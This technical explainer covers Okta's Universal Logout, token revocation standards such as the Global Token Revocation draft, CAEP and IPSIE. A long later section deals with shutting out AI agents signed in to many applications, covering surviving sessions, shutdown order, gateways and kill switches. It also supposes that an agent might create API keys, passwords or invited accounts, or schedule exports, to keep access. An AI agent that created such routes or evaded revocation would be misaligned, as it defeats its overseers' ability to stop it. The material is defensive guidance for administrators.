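Okta's ordinary logout does less than Universal Logout. Okta tells developers that when a user starts a single logout in one application, her sessions there and at Okta end, but her sessions at other applications might continue. A travel site, for example, could let her keep adding to her cart and require a new sign-in only at checkout. That may be enough for a user who has finished work for the day, but not for one whose session cookie has been stolen.

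### From a risk signal to a logout

Automatic logouts require Identity Threat Protection, an Okta product that monitors changes in risk. According to Okta's *Universal Logout*, an administrator can also end a user's sessions manually from the user's risk profile. Customers who have only Okta's adaptive multi-factor authentication product can use only the manual option.

Suppose that at 10:00 Okta's software decides that someone else is probably using Ines's account. If her company has set a policy for this, the following happens:

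1. Okta raises Ines's risk level, which triggers the policy. The company has chosen in advance whether the policy signs her out of Okta, her applications or both.
2. Okta clears the cookies and tokens it has issued for her.
3. Okta calls each application for which an administrator has turned on Universal Logout.
4. Each application ends whatever its own interface allows.

Okta's *Configure Universal Logout for supported apps* tells administrators to prepare for step 3 by setting up a service account at each application and entering its credentials in Okta. The calls differ by application. For Dropbox, Okta points to one function that lists a user's devices and another that revokes their sessions in a batch. For Google Workspace, it points to a single sign-out function. For PagerDuty, which alerts engineers to outages, it gives instructions for deleting the permissions that the user has granted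 to other software.

These credentials are themselves a risk because a service account that can end sessions may also be able to take other actions in the same application. The company should give the account as few permissions as the application allows.

An automatic logout triggered by a false alarm can also interrupt someone's work in many applications at once. Ramji, an Okta executive, told Computer Weekly that Universal Logout would at first be opt-in for customers of Auth0, which Okta owns, so that companies could work out the consequences before their users started losing sessions.

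### What each trigger clears at Okta

Okta distinguishes four triggers. An administrator can clear the user's sessions, or the user's risk level can violate the entity risk policy. A session can also stop meeting the global session policy, which governs sign-in to Okta itself, or the authentication policy for one application. Okta's *Universal Logout revocations* lists what each of them clears:

| Issued by Okta | Administrator clears sessions | Entity risk policy | Global session policy | Authentication policy |
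|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session cookies, access tokens and refresh tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes, for one device | Yes, for one application |
| State tokens, password reset tokens and account unlock tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes, for one device | No |
| API tokens | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tokens from custom authorization servers | No | No | No | No |

If Ines is signed in to Okta on a laptop and a phone and only the laptop violates the global session policy, her Okta session on the phone continues. Clearing the password reset tokens prevents an intruder who has already requested a reset link from using it.

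API tokens are credentials that scripts use to call Okta's own programming interface. If an intruder created one in an administrator's name, a violation of either session-related policy would not revoke it, but the administrator's command would.

The last row shows a larger gap. A company can set up a custom authorization server in Okta to issue tokens for its own APIs, and none of the four triggers revokes those tokens. Software that holds one could keep working after a Universal Logout, and the company would have to revoke the token separately.

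The table also covers only what Okta issued, so it omits the tracker's own cookie. Whether that cookie stops working depends on step 3.

### Which applications take part

In July 2026, Okta's *Third-party apps that support Universal Logout* listed 16 applications with full support, counting Google Workspace and Google Cloud Platform separately. It also listed 11 entries with partial support, one of which covered many Microsoft products.

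Very few of the thousands of applications in Okta's catalogue support Universal Logout, but those that do include Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, Salesforce, Slack and Zoom, where many office workers spend most of their day. Okta's list of supported applications leaves out any that a company connects itself through the Global Token Revocation request. Ines's expenses system, like other specialised products, is unlikely to be on the list.

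"Full support" covers quite different results:

- Surf suspends the user. She can't return by signing in again, and someone has to restore her through Surf's console or programming interface.
- Slack takes part only if the customer has its enterprise plan.
- Google signs the user out of both Workspace and Cloud Platform when Okta triggers a logout for Workspace, because the two share one sign-in system.
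- Cerby passes the logout on. According to Cerby, it ends the user's sessions and tokens in the applications she reaches through it, provided that the company created her Cerby account from Okta.

A company that tests Universal Logout with Slack therefore learns little about how it will work in Surf. The difference matters most after a false alarm, because a Slack user only has to sign in again, while a Surf user has to contact an administrator.

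Support for Universal Logout also varies among Okta's own products. According to Okta's *Universal Logout supported apps and devices*, most of them share one sign-in system, so logging out of one ends the user's access to all of those products. Universal Logout is not available for Okta Identity Governance or for Okta Privileged Access, which controls access to some of a company's most sensitive systems.

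Universal Logout can also sign a user out of her computer. The computer checks Okta for sign-out commands about every 15 minutes, on a "best-effort" basis. It needs a connection to Okta to receive them, so if a thief takes Ines's laptop offline, the laptop will not receive the command.

### Why Microsoft's applications stay open

Okta explains what "partial" means only for Microsoft's applications. Universal Logout revokes their refresh tokens, but the user's sessions continue until her existing access tokens expire or she signs out. The time limit varies by application.

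With Entra ID's default token lifetime of one hour, a mail program that obtained its token at 09:45 could keep reading Ines's mail until 10:45, despite the alarm at 10:00. An intruder who obtained a token at 09:59 would have 59 minutes after the alarm, long enough to copy a lot of mail.

*Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens CM0077*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, states that nobody can revoke a Microsoft 365 access token. Microsoft now describes an exception for applications that support continuous access evaluation, where administrators can revoke both access and session tokens. Okta doesn't mention this exception in its description of partial support, so a company should test whether it applies to Universal Logout.

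Since June 2026, Microsoft's emergency procedure for cutting off a user has included steps that need no scripting. An administrator opens the user's page in the Entra admin center, clears "Account enabled", saves the change and selects "Revoke sessions". The button revokes refresh tokens but, despite its name, does not end the applications' own sessions. Disabling the user's registered devices, or cutting off many users at once, still requires PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting tool.

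Some companies also keep accounts on their own servers in Active Directory, Microsoft's older system. Microsoft tells them to disable the user there and reset the user's password twice. Some systems accept a hash, a scrambled copy of the password, in place of the password itself. The second reset reduces the risk that an intruder who stole the old password's hash can still use it while the change spreads between servers.

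An administrator who has Microsoft's device management can also wipe company data from a laptop or phone, but only once the device connects to the internet.

Revoking a user's tokens forces a new sign-in but doesn't disable the account, so an intruder who can pass the sign-in checks can get new tokens. The same is true of Universal Logout at most applications. After dismissing an employee, the company therefore also has to disable the account.

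Here is what the 10:00 alarm might do to several of Ines's sessions, assuming that every call succeeds:

| Where she is signed in | What happens | When access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Slack, on the enterprise plan | Slack resets her sessions | Soon after 10:00 |
| Surf | Surf suspends her | Soon after 10:00, until someone restores her |
| Her laptop, if it is online | It collects the sign-out command | By about 10:15 |
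| Her mail program, with a token from 09:45 | Entra ID refuses the next token exchange | 10:45 |
| An expenses system without support | Nothing | When its own cookie expires |

### One request for every application

Okta had to adapt Universal Logout to each supplier's interface, and few suppliers have a suitable one. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a common request that any application could accept. Aaron Parecki works for Okta, and Universal Logout already uses his design for SAML and OpenID Connect applications that a company connects itself.

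The proposal deals with tokens that applications issue themselves. Suppose Ines has the tracker's app on her phone. She signs in through Okta, and the tracker's server then gives the app an access token and a refresh token of its own. Okta did not issue these tokens and can't revoke them, so it has to ask the tracker:

```
POST /global-token-revocation
Host: tracker.example
Content-Type: application/json
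Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...

{
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "iss_sub",
    "iss": "https://login.example.com",
    "sub": "ines-7305"
  }
}
```

The caller can be an identity provider or another outside party that the tracker has authorised, such as a security tool that has detected odd behaviour. It can identify Ines by her email address, by the tracker's own identifier for her account, or by the identity provider's address and subject identifier, as in this example. Okta's settings offer the first and third options. Email is convenient for SAML applications, but it fails if the tracker has a different address on file, perhaps because an intruder changed it.

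The long string after `Bearer` proves who is calling. Parecki recommends a signed JSON Web Token, the format that logout tokens also use, with a lifetime of five minutes. Okta requires this method for applications that a company connects itself. The identity provider should sign the token with the key it already uses for sign-ins. The tracker can then check the signature without a new shared secret, and Okta doesn't need an administrator's password for the tracker.

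Ines's name is in the body of the request, outside the signed token, so anyone who captured the token could attach it to a different user's name. The tracker must reject a token whose unique label it has already seen, which prevents this reuse once the original request has arrived.

### What the application must revoke

After checking the request and finding Ines's account, the tracker has three duties:

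1. It must revoke all her active refresh tokens, including any with offline access.
2. It should invalidate her access tokens.
3. It must authenticate her again before it issues new tokens.

The second duty is weaker because some access tokens are self-contained. A server that receives one checks its signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so deleting a record at the issuer has no effect. If the token is a reference to a stored record, the tracker can delete that record and the token stops working immediately. For self-contained tokens, Parecki suggests that the issuer publish a compressed list of token statuses for other servers to check.

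None of the three duties mentions browser cookies. Parecki clearly expects more, since he warns that a request should log the user out of all her devices. But the tracker could revoke the phone app's tokens, leave Ines's browser session open, and still meet all three duties. A company that wants browser sessions to end should ask the supplier specifically about them and test the result with an open browser.

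The request also doesn't affect tokens that the tracker obtained from another party, such as the refresh token for Ines's calendar. The identity provider must revoke that token itself.

Re-authentication can also leave a gap, because Parecki does not specify that Ines must sign in through the identity provider. If the tracker also accepts passwords and an intruder has set one, the intruder may be able to re-authenticate with it. The 2018 Single Sign-Off proposal closed this gap by making the user set a new password.

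### What the replies reveal

The tracker answers with a status code and no further explanation:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 204 | The tracker has accepted the request and begun revoking |
| 400 | The request is malformed, or the tracker does not support that way of naming the user |
| 401 | The caller's credentials are invalid |
| 403 | The caller lacks permission |
| 404 | The tracker has no such user |
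| 422 | The tracker could not log the user out |

The 404 is an improvement on back-channel logout, where an application reports success even if it finds no session to end. If Okta has the wrong email address for Ines, the 404 signals the problem and an administrator can correct the address.

A 204 response confirms only that the tracker has started the revocation process. The tracker may send it before the work is finished, and can send it even when its access tokens can't be revoked. For callers that need confirmation, revision 06 of the proposal added an optional second message, which the tracker sends once it has revoked all of the user's tokens and started requiring a new sign-in.

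### How it differs from earlier requests

OAuth, the standard that defines access and refresh tokens, has had a revocation request since 2013. The software that holds a token sends it to the issuer to report that the token is no longer needed, one token per request. Okta could not use this to cut off Ines's phone because Okta does not have the phone's tokens. A Global Token Revocation request identifies the user instead, and the application finds every token it has issued for her.

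Parecki considers back-channel logout the closest existing standard but objects that it requires OpenID Connect, does not mention access tokens, and normally leaves refresh tokens with offline access valid. His request also works with SAML, but it can't be limited to a single session. If Okta used it because Ines's laptop had violated a policy, the tracker would have to revoke the tokens on her phone too. That is sensible after a theft but makes the request unsuitable for an ordinary logout.

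Because each request has such a wide effect, anyone who controls the caller's credentials can lock people out of their work. Parecki recommends credentials that permit only revocation and cover only one customer's users. He also warns that a dishonest application could set up a revocation address just to collect users' identifiers and the caller's credentials, so each credential should work at only one address.

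### An expired draft in a working product

Global Token Revocation is an individual draft, not a standard. Parecki submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. Anyone may submit an individual draft, and it has no formal standing. In June 2026, the responsible working group's document list, IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)*, included it among related drafts rather than those the group had adopted.

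Revision 06 appeared in February 2026 and expired on 28 August. Drafts expire after six months unless the author posts a new revision, so expiry alone does not mean Parecki has abandoned the idea. But by late November, Parecki had posted no newer revision, and a search found no successor.

Developers can still implement the request, and they need it for Universal Logout to work with an application that has no ready-made connection. They would be relying on one company's product and a draft that could still change. The signed token that Okta requires, for example, appeared in the draft only with revision 06. Most of the work should still be useful if the format changes, because the larger task is finding and ending all of a user's sessions, which any successor would also require.

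### An event instead of a command

The OpenID Foundation has finished a related standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines notices that services send one another about users, devices and sessions. *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) announced the final version in September 2025. One of the notices is the session-revoked event, which *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines as a signal that a particular session has been revoked. The event can identify one session, or a user's sessions on one device, and can give a reason such as access attempts from several regions. The receiver decides how to respond, so if Okta sent the event to the tracker, the tracker could end Ines's session, ask for a second factor or do nothing. The Global Token Revocation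 proposal, by contrast, lists what the receiver of a request must do.

An application can ignore either a Global Token Revocation request or the event, so the practical difference between them is smaller than it sounds. But an application that accepts the request without revoking the refresh tokens violates the proposed specification, and a customer can test for that. Before testing how an application responds to the event, the customer has to agree with the supplier on what the response should be.

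*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0*, a July draft by Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber (2026), requires products to support only one of three uses: session revocation, credential changes or changes in device compliance. A product can therefore conform without supporting the session-revoked event. Products that do support it must include a reason for administrators, but the draft does not specify what the receiver must end. The draft also lets applications collect events by polling, so an expenses system behind a firewall can receive them even if back-channel logout requests cannot reach it.

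The two designs can also work together. In Parecki's proposal, the application can send a session-revoked event back to the caller as confirmation.

### What IPSIE asks of enterprise applications

Companies that buy applications now face several logout messages, each with its own options. In late 2024, the OpenID Foundation set up the IPSIE (Interoperability Profiling for Secure Identity in the Enterprise) working group to reduce the number of choices. Parecki is a co-chair. According to the OpenID Foundation's *IPSIE Working Group*, the group's scope includes single sign-on, account creation and removal, logout and token revocation.

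IPSIE mostly selects from existing standards and makes optional parts of them mandatory. *IPSIE WG Update* (Saxe, 2025) describes two sets of levels, one for sessions and one for accounts, in which higher levels add security requirements. If the working group finds a function missing, it asks the relevant standards body to add it.

The lowest session level, SL1, sets a time limit on application sessions but does not require logout. Saxe explained in an August 2025 GitHub comment that logout started by the identity provider or the application belongs to SL2 and SL3 (deansaxe, 2025). The group was still drafting SL1 at the time and hoped to deliver the OpenID Connect version of it that September.

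An application could therefore meet SL1 and still keep Ines signed in after the 10:00 alarm, until the time limit it received that morning expires. A company that wants to end the session by sending a request has to ask suppliers for more than SL1.

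## Shutting out an AI agent signed in to many services

An AI agent carries out tasks by operating applications through a browser or their programming interfaces. To stop one, a company has to end the same scattered sessions and tokens as it would for a person, but the agent can do far more than a person in the time this takes. The agent also often uses a person's account, so shutting it out can shut that person out too. Livingston (2026) reports in *The AI agent kill switch problem* that 41% of organisations say an AI agent has led to a security incident.

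### A remote browser or a set of tokens

Suppose Ines has an agent that prepares supplier payments. The company that makes the agent runs a browser for it on its own servers. Ines signs in once in that browser through her employer's identity provider, using her password and second factor, and the identity provider sets its cookie there as it would on any new device.

The agent now has its own identity-provider session, with a different `sid` from the sessions on Ines's laptop and phone. Each time it opens another application, the identity provider checks the session cookie and authenticates the agent as Ines. When Ines logs out on her laptop, the agent's session continues, just as her phone's would. To end it, someone has to log out in the remote browser or terminate that session from the identity provider's administration pages.

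An agent that instead runs inside Ines's own browser shares her cookies, so her logout affects the agent the same way it affects her. People also give agents copies of their session cookies, passwords and tokens, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). Like a stolen cookie, such a copy stops working only when the server cancels the session.

An agent can also work without a browser session, using tokens that Ines granted it on a consent page. If it works while she is away, it needs offline access, which normally survives a logout.

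Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. The agent authenticates to an MCP server, which then authenticates to the application. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper by South for the OpenID Foundation (2025), says that MCP has not fully standardised the connection between the server and the application, and that many servers use custom code for it. If an administrator cancels only the agent's token for the MCP server, the server may still hold a working token for the application, which another agent or an intruder could use.

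One MCP deployment can include several clients, servers and authorization servers (the services that issue tokens), as the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* points out. An administrator may have to revoke tokens at each authorization server separately.

Some agents hold none of the user's credentials. Stevens (2026), in *From an Entra Sign-In to an Agent Session*, describes an agent that never receives the employee's Entra ID token. The company's server checks the token, looks up which employee owns the session, and calls the agent under its own identity. Logging the employee out of Entra ID therefore can't end the agent's session directly. The server will refuse the employee's new messages once the token expires, but the company has to intervene at the server or the agent to stop a task already running.

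### A constructed case with ten applications

In this invented case, each application behaves in a way that earlier sections described. On 1 December, Ines's agent opens ten applications at 08:00, seven in its remote browser and three with tokens. The agent stays busy, so no session ends through inactivity. At 10:00 an administrator notices strange payments and ends every identity-provider session for Ines's account, but does nothing else.

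Ines typed the password herself, so the agent can't sign in again without her. The identity provider can send back-channel and SOAP logout requests, which all arrive at once.

| Application | How the agent gets in | What happens | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project tracker | Browser | Deletes the session after a back-channel logout request | 10:00 |
| Travel booking | Browser | Ends the session after a SAML logout request over SOAP | 10:00 |
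| Customer database | Browser | Gets no request, but rechecks with the identity provider every 45 minutes | 10:15 |
| Mail | Tokens without offline access | The identity provider revokes the refresh token, but the access token from 09:45 lasts an hour | 10:45 |
| Expenses | Browser | Supports only front-channel logout, and no frame loads in the agent's browser; sessions last 8 hours | 16:00 |
| Personnel system | Browser | Supports only SAML logout by browser redirect; sessions last 10 hours | 18:00 |
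| Wiki | Browser | Replies 200, but its logout code only deletes a browser cookie; sessions last 12 hours | 20:00 |
| File store | Tokens that the file store issued | Gets no request; its refresh token lasts 14 days | By 09:00 on 15 December |
| Supplier portal | Browser | Has no logout support; sessions last 30 days | 08:00 on 31 December |
| Calendar | Tokens with offline access | The refresh token stays valid | When someone revokes it |

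The file store's refresh token expires at 08:00 on 15 December, but the agent could use it just before then to get one last access token, which would work for another hour.

The agent can still use eight of the ten applications at 10:01, six at 10:46 and three at midnight. The identity provider's log makes the logout look more complete than it is, because it shows three logout requests, to the tracker, the travel system and the wiki, and three replies reporting success.

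If someone had instead clicked "log out" in the agent's remote browser, the redirects could have ended the personnel session, and a hidden frame could have ended the expenses session if the browser sent the cookie. Six applications would still have been open at 10:01. If Ines had logged out only on her laptop, with requests that named the laptop's `sid`, all seven of the agent's browser sessions would have stayed open.

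### The odds that every session ends

Suppose that each application ends the agent's session with probability *p*, and that the applications succeed or fail independently. The probability that all *n* of them end it is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ:

| Probability for each application | All of 10 applications | All of 50 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

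If an agent is signed in to ten applications and logout works nine times in ten on each, the company fails to shut the agent out completely about two times in three. To be 95% sure of shutting it out of all ten, the company needs logout to work 99.5% of the time on each. Calzavara and colleagues measured 79% for immediate logout on live websites, using the sites' own logout buttons. At that rate, all ten logouts would succeed only about 9% of the time.

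In practice, applications share causes of failure, so their logout failures are not independent. Several may use the same faulty sign-in library or sit behind the same firewall. If the identity provider signs its logout tokens with a key that the applications don't recognise, they will all reject the tokens. When an administrator ends a session remotely, all the applications that depend on frames in the user's browser to log users out fail together.

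In an extreme case, a single fault disables logout at all ten applications 10% of the time and nothing else goes wrong. The company then shuts the agent out completely 90% of the time instead of 35%. The average number of surviving sessions is still one, but either all ten survive or none do. The formula also leaves out differences between applications. The supplier portal never responds to a logout, so its *p* is 0, and the chance of ending all ten sessions is 0 however well the others work.

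An agent can do a great deal of harm with one session that survives logout. At ten actions a minute, it can take 4,800 actions in eight hours. A person who stayed signed in by mistake would probably stop using the session before then.

### The order of shutdown

The administrator might be tempted to begin with the application where the damage is happening. Suppose she ends the agent's tracker session while its identity-provider session is still active. Within about six seconds, the agent tries its next action, and the tracker redirects the browser to the identity provider. The identity provider finds its own cookie and signs the agent back in without showing a login page, so the agent loses a few seconds at most. Tokens have the same weakness, because an agent that loses an access token can use its refresh token to get another. The administrator should therefore work from the identity provider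 outwards:

1. **Block new sign-ins.** She disables the account or adds a rule that refuses it. This also stops an agent that knows the password.
2. **End the account's identity-provider sessions**, including the one in the remote browser.
3. **Revoke refresh tokens.** She does this at the identity provider and at every application that issues its own.
4. **End application sessions one by one**, starting where the agent could do the most harm.
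5. **Test each application.** A reply of 200 is not enough.

She should also stop the agent's program if she can reach it, though it may run on another company's servers. This may be the quickest way to halt the damage, but she still needs to take the other steps because the program's stored cookies and tokens would keep working for anyone who had copied them or who restarted the program.

In the ten-application case, step 3 would cut off the calendar once its last access token expired. The administrator would still have to visit the customer database, expenses, personnel system, wiki, file store and supplier portal. If each took three minutes, she would finish the sixth at 10:18, by which time the agent could have taken 180 more actions there. The mail token might work until 10:45 whatever she did.

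To test a browser session, she can use the agent's saved cookie to request a page that only a signed-in user can see. To test a token, she can use it for a harmless call, such as reading the account's name. If she skipped step 1, the identity provider might silently sign the browser back in, making a deleted session look as though it were still active.

The agent may have created other ways to get in, such as an API key, a password set inside an application or an invited account. It may also have scheduled a payment or data export that the application will carry out without another sign-in. The administrator has to check each application for these, because the identity provider has no record of them.

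### Sign-ins in progress

Some sign-ins will be half finished when the administrator blocks the account. Suppose the agent begins signing in to an eleventh application, a contract archive, at 09:59:58, and the identity provider issues an authorization code just before the block at 10:00:00. The archive then sends the code to the identity provider, which should refuse to exchange it because the account is now blocked.

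If the archive has already exchanged the code, the identity provider can no longer refuse the sign-in. The archive may then open the session at 10:00:02, just after the logout request, unless it keeps a list of recently ended sessions.

The administrator therefore needs to check a second time for sessions that began after the block. With the lifetime in the OpenID Connect specification's sample, an ID token issued at 10:00 could open a session until almost 10:17, so a check after 10:17 should find any such sessions. With SAML, the administrator needs to make the same second check after the assertions expire.

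### When the agent uses a person's account

Most of the steps above also affect Ines. A back-channel logout by `sub` ends her sessions along with the agent's, and disabling her account stops her work. An administrator who only suspects a problem may hesitate to interrupt a finance director's work on the last day of the quarter, and the agent keeps working in the meantime.

A logout by `sid` can sign out the agent and leave Ines signed in, because the agent's remote browser has its own session. The administrator has to identify that session first, and applications have to support logout by `sid`. If the agent uses a copy of Ines's cookie, the logout can't sign out the agent without signing out Ines, since both copies have the same `sid`. The logout also doesn't block the account, so an agent with her password can sign in again.

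Sharing an account also makes it hard to tell that something is wrong. The OpenID Foundation's reply to NIST describes insurance companies whose agents decide claims while signed in as human adjusters, and private equity firms whose assistants read email and documents with partners' credentials. All of these actions are logged under the adjusters' and partners' names, so after an incident an investigator can't tell from the logs which actions were the agent's. South's white paper calls it nearly impossible to distinguish a browser agent's actions from its user's.

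The "single most important recommendation" in the reply to NIST is therefore to give agents separate identities. The reply also calls for a way to revoke an agent's identity immediately without affecting the person's account or other agents. If the payments agent has its own account, with `sub` set to `agent-payments-4`, companies can do this with the logout methods they already have. A logout request for that `sub` ends all of the agent's sessions at an application without ending any of Ines's.

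Sometimes the agent has to act for Ines, for example to read files that only she may open. An access token can then name both of them:

```json
{
  "sub": "ines-7305",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-payments-4" }
}
```

Here `sub` identifies the person who delegated the authority, and `act` identifies the agent using it. An application could refuse every token with this agent in `act` and continue to serve Ines. But a back-channel logout token has no standard place for the agent's name, so the company would need another way to tell the application which agent to refuse.

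One agent can use both methods. In *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, Stevens (2026) chooses between them for each tool. The agent uses a token on the employee's behalf for one query, and its own identity for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The company's server sends email after someone approves it. This limits what the agent can do with each credential, but shutting the agent out takes a separate action for each route.

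### What a separate identity costs

A separate account needs an owner, permissions in each application, regular review and eventual removal. Some applications also charge for another user. A company with 200 agents, each using ten applications, has 2,000 sets of permissions to manage. According to the OpenID Foundation, organisations often give their identity teams days rather than months to connect an agent, so the teams reuse existing API keys.

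*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a draft whose co-authors include people at Anthropic and OpenAI, aims to remove part of this work. An application's authorization server would be configured once to trust the platform that hosts the agents. The platform would then vouch for each agent with a signed message and an identifier that it never reuses. The authorization server would not reject an agent merely because the agent was new to it.

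That would save an administrator from setting up every agent by hand, but a block on one agent might not apply to a replacement that the platform started with a new identifier. A company would need to stop the platform from vouching for replacements, or write its rule to cover the whole group of agents. The draft also leaves out agents that act on behalf of a user.

Permissions are harder to set when an agent works for several people. The reply to NIST gives the example of an agent in a chat channel whose twelve members have different access rights. If the agent can read everything that any member may see, it can reveal files to members who aren't allowed to see them. If it can read only what all twelve may see, it may be of little use. Giving the agent its own identity shows which agent acted, but someone still has to decide whose permissions it should have.

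Giving an agent its own identity can also reduce the privacy of the person it acts for. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying agents means for these people. If Ines's agent gives the same identifier to every service, those services could combine their records into a profile of her. To address this conflict, South's white paper suggests cryptographic proofs that an agent has permission without revealing which agent it is, but says that combining these with existing standards is still a significant challenge. The case for separate identities seems strong inside one company, where the employer already runs the identity provider, but weaker for a consumer whose agent visits unrelated shops.

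### Limiting what the agent can do before access ends

A company can prepare for logouts that fail by limiting how long access lasts without a fresh check. For an agent that takes ten actions a minute, the longest delays after a block at the identity provider would be as follows:

| Control | Longest delay | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour application session | 8 hours | 4,800 |
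| One-hour access token | 1 hour | 600 |
| Account deactivation, sent every 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 400 |
| Recheck with the identity provider every 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 150 |
| Five-minute access token | 5 minutes | 50 |
| Block at a gateway | Seconds | One or two |

**Short application sessions** suit agents better than people, who may find frequent sign-ins annoying. An agent can sign in again silently every 15 minutes while its identity-provider session is active, so short application sessions don't shut it out until that session ends. Many applications also apply the same time limit to everybody, so a limit that suits agents may interrupt people.

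The OpenID Foundation recommends that most agents' tokens expire within minutes, but it also describes a live system that stored four-month tokens for its agents. An agent taking ten actions a minute could take about 1.7 million actions before such a token expired.

With **periodic rechecking**, an application keeps its session but confirms every few minutes that the identity provider still accepts the account. This creates less load than checking on every request. If 1,000 agents each used ten applications, and each application rechecked every 15 minutes, the identity provider would receive about 11 checks a second. The company also has to decide whether applications should end their sessions when the identity provider is down, which would stop every agent, or keep them, which would let an intruder continue.

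A recheck can also distinguish the agent's session from Ines's when they share an account, because it tests the identity-provider session in one browser. Rechecking through a hidden frame works poorly in browsers that block third-party cookies, so a full-page redirect is more reliable.

**Account deactivation** usually reaches applications through SCIM, the standard for provisioning, which lets an identity provider mark the agent's account inactive or delete it. The table's figure of 400 actions assumes that the application then ends open sessions, which not every application does.

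South's white paper recommends deleting an agent's identity through SCIM when the agent is compromised or no longer needed, because an identity that is only revoked may keep its registration and trust relationships. It also describes an experimental SCIM extension that gives agents their own record type, with owners and group memberships. During an incident, deactivating the identity first is safer because deletion might remove records that an investigator needs.

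**A gateway** is the most effective option where a company can use one. All the agent's requests pass through it, and it holds the credentials for the applications, while the agent has only a credential for the gateway. The gateway can also swap a detailed agent token for the simple API key that an older application expects, as the white paper points out. When the administrator blocks the agent at the gateway, the applications don't have to do anything.

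This works only if the agent has no way around the gateway. A remote browser hosted by an outside provider may connect to applications directly, and so can anyone with a copied cookie. The company could configure each application to accept the account only from the gateway's address, if the application supports that. The gateway also has to close connections that are already open. The OpenID Foundation warns that security tools can no longer inspect messages when a connection switches to WebSocket, which keeps one connection open for a stream of traffic. A gateway that checks permission only at the start could therefore leave an existing stream running. An outage at the gateway also stops every agent, although this may be acceptable for agents.

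A company can limit the number of actions instead of the time. The OpenID Foundation's white paper proposes credentials that allow a fixed number of operations. A limit of 100 would stop the payments agent after ten minutes at its usual speed, or after ten seconds if it suddenly took ten actions a second. A time limit protects much less against a sudden increase in speed. Choosing the number is difficult, because a limit that is safe for payments may be too low for reading files.

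Delegation makes an agent harder to shut out. The payments agent may ask a second agent to check invoices and give it a narrower token. Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder create that token without contacting the issuer. If Ines then withdraws the first agent's access, she has no clear way to cancel the second agent's token immediately, which is why the white paper calls revocation "largely unsolved". The alternative is to require the first agent to request each narrower token from a central server. This slows the agents down a little, but the server can refuse the next request once Ines has withdrawn access.

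### Standards work in 2025 and 2026

The OpenID Foundation commissioned its white paper in April 2025 and published it that October. For shutting out agents, the paper relies mostly on work already under way, including the Foundation's Shared Signals events and the IPSIE profiles. It also describes OpenID Provider Commands, which let an identity provider send an application a signed instruction, such as "Unauthorize" to end an account's session. Like a back-channel logout request, the command works only in applications that support it.

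The Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group* collects use cases and identifies gaps, but leaves protocols to other groups. One of several proposals, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025), describes standard ways for a token to identify an agent and the chain of delegation behind it. This would tell an application which agent is calling, which it must know to refuse one agent while still serving others.

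Flanagan (2026) notes in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that two unrelated proposals are called AAuth. Dick Hardt's proposal is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. The one by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White would extend OAuth.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is an IETF draft that the working group on identity for software workloads has adopted and replaced with its own version. The adopted work has more standing than an individual draft such as Global Token Revocation, but it is not yet a standard. The June text, IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program with its own identity, and describes how to apply existing standards to it. When the agent acts for a user, the audit trail should record the user as well.

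The draft's requirements for revocation are weaker. According to a summary by API Evangelist, a site that reviews programming interfaces, participants *may* subscribe to Shared Signals and *must* stop using cached tokens once a revocation arrives. A participant that never subscribes might not learn of the revocation and could keep using its cached tokens. The company also can't depend on a compromised agent to discard its tokens, so the application that receives them has to refuse them.

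W3C, the main standards body for the web, is hosting a newer effort. Its *Call for Participation in Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group* (2026) lists revocation and managing credentials over their lifetime among the group's planned results.

### What the "kill switch" products do

Identity software vendors now sell emergency controls for agents, which they often call kill switches. Okta's descriptions of its own vary considerably. When it announced its plans for agents, Okta claimed that "Universal Logout for AI Agents" can "instantly revoke all access tokens" and cut off an agent across the whole company. Okta's *Give every AI agent an identity* describes a "programmatic kill switch".

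According to Okta's support page, an administrator has to manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server that issues its tokens. After that the agent can't get new tokens, but existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them separately. Unusual behaviour by the agent doesn't trigger this shutdown automatically. Okta says it plans to add automatic triggers, and for now advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and written instructions for staff.

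The product's datasheet also describes a manual switch, which Okta says prevents "new token requests and future authorizations", a narrower claim than revoking every token. The support page gives the most exact account, so a customer should assume that the switch blocks new access but leaves the agent with any access it already has. Universal Logout covers only some applications, which is another reason to test what happens to browser sessions.

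If other software gets its tokens from the same authorization server, disabling the server will also stop that software from renewing them. A company that wants to stop one agent without stopping the rest may therefore need a separate authorization server for that agent, or for a small group of agents.

Okta's comparison of its two agent products lists the kill switch only under the fuller one, Okta for AI Agents. The simpler one, Agent SSO, registers agents and gives them tokens for applications that support Okta's preferred connection method. An administrator has to know about an agent before she can disable it, and Okta says the fuller product can also find unregistered agents by watching which permissions people grant in browsers that the company manages.

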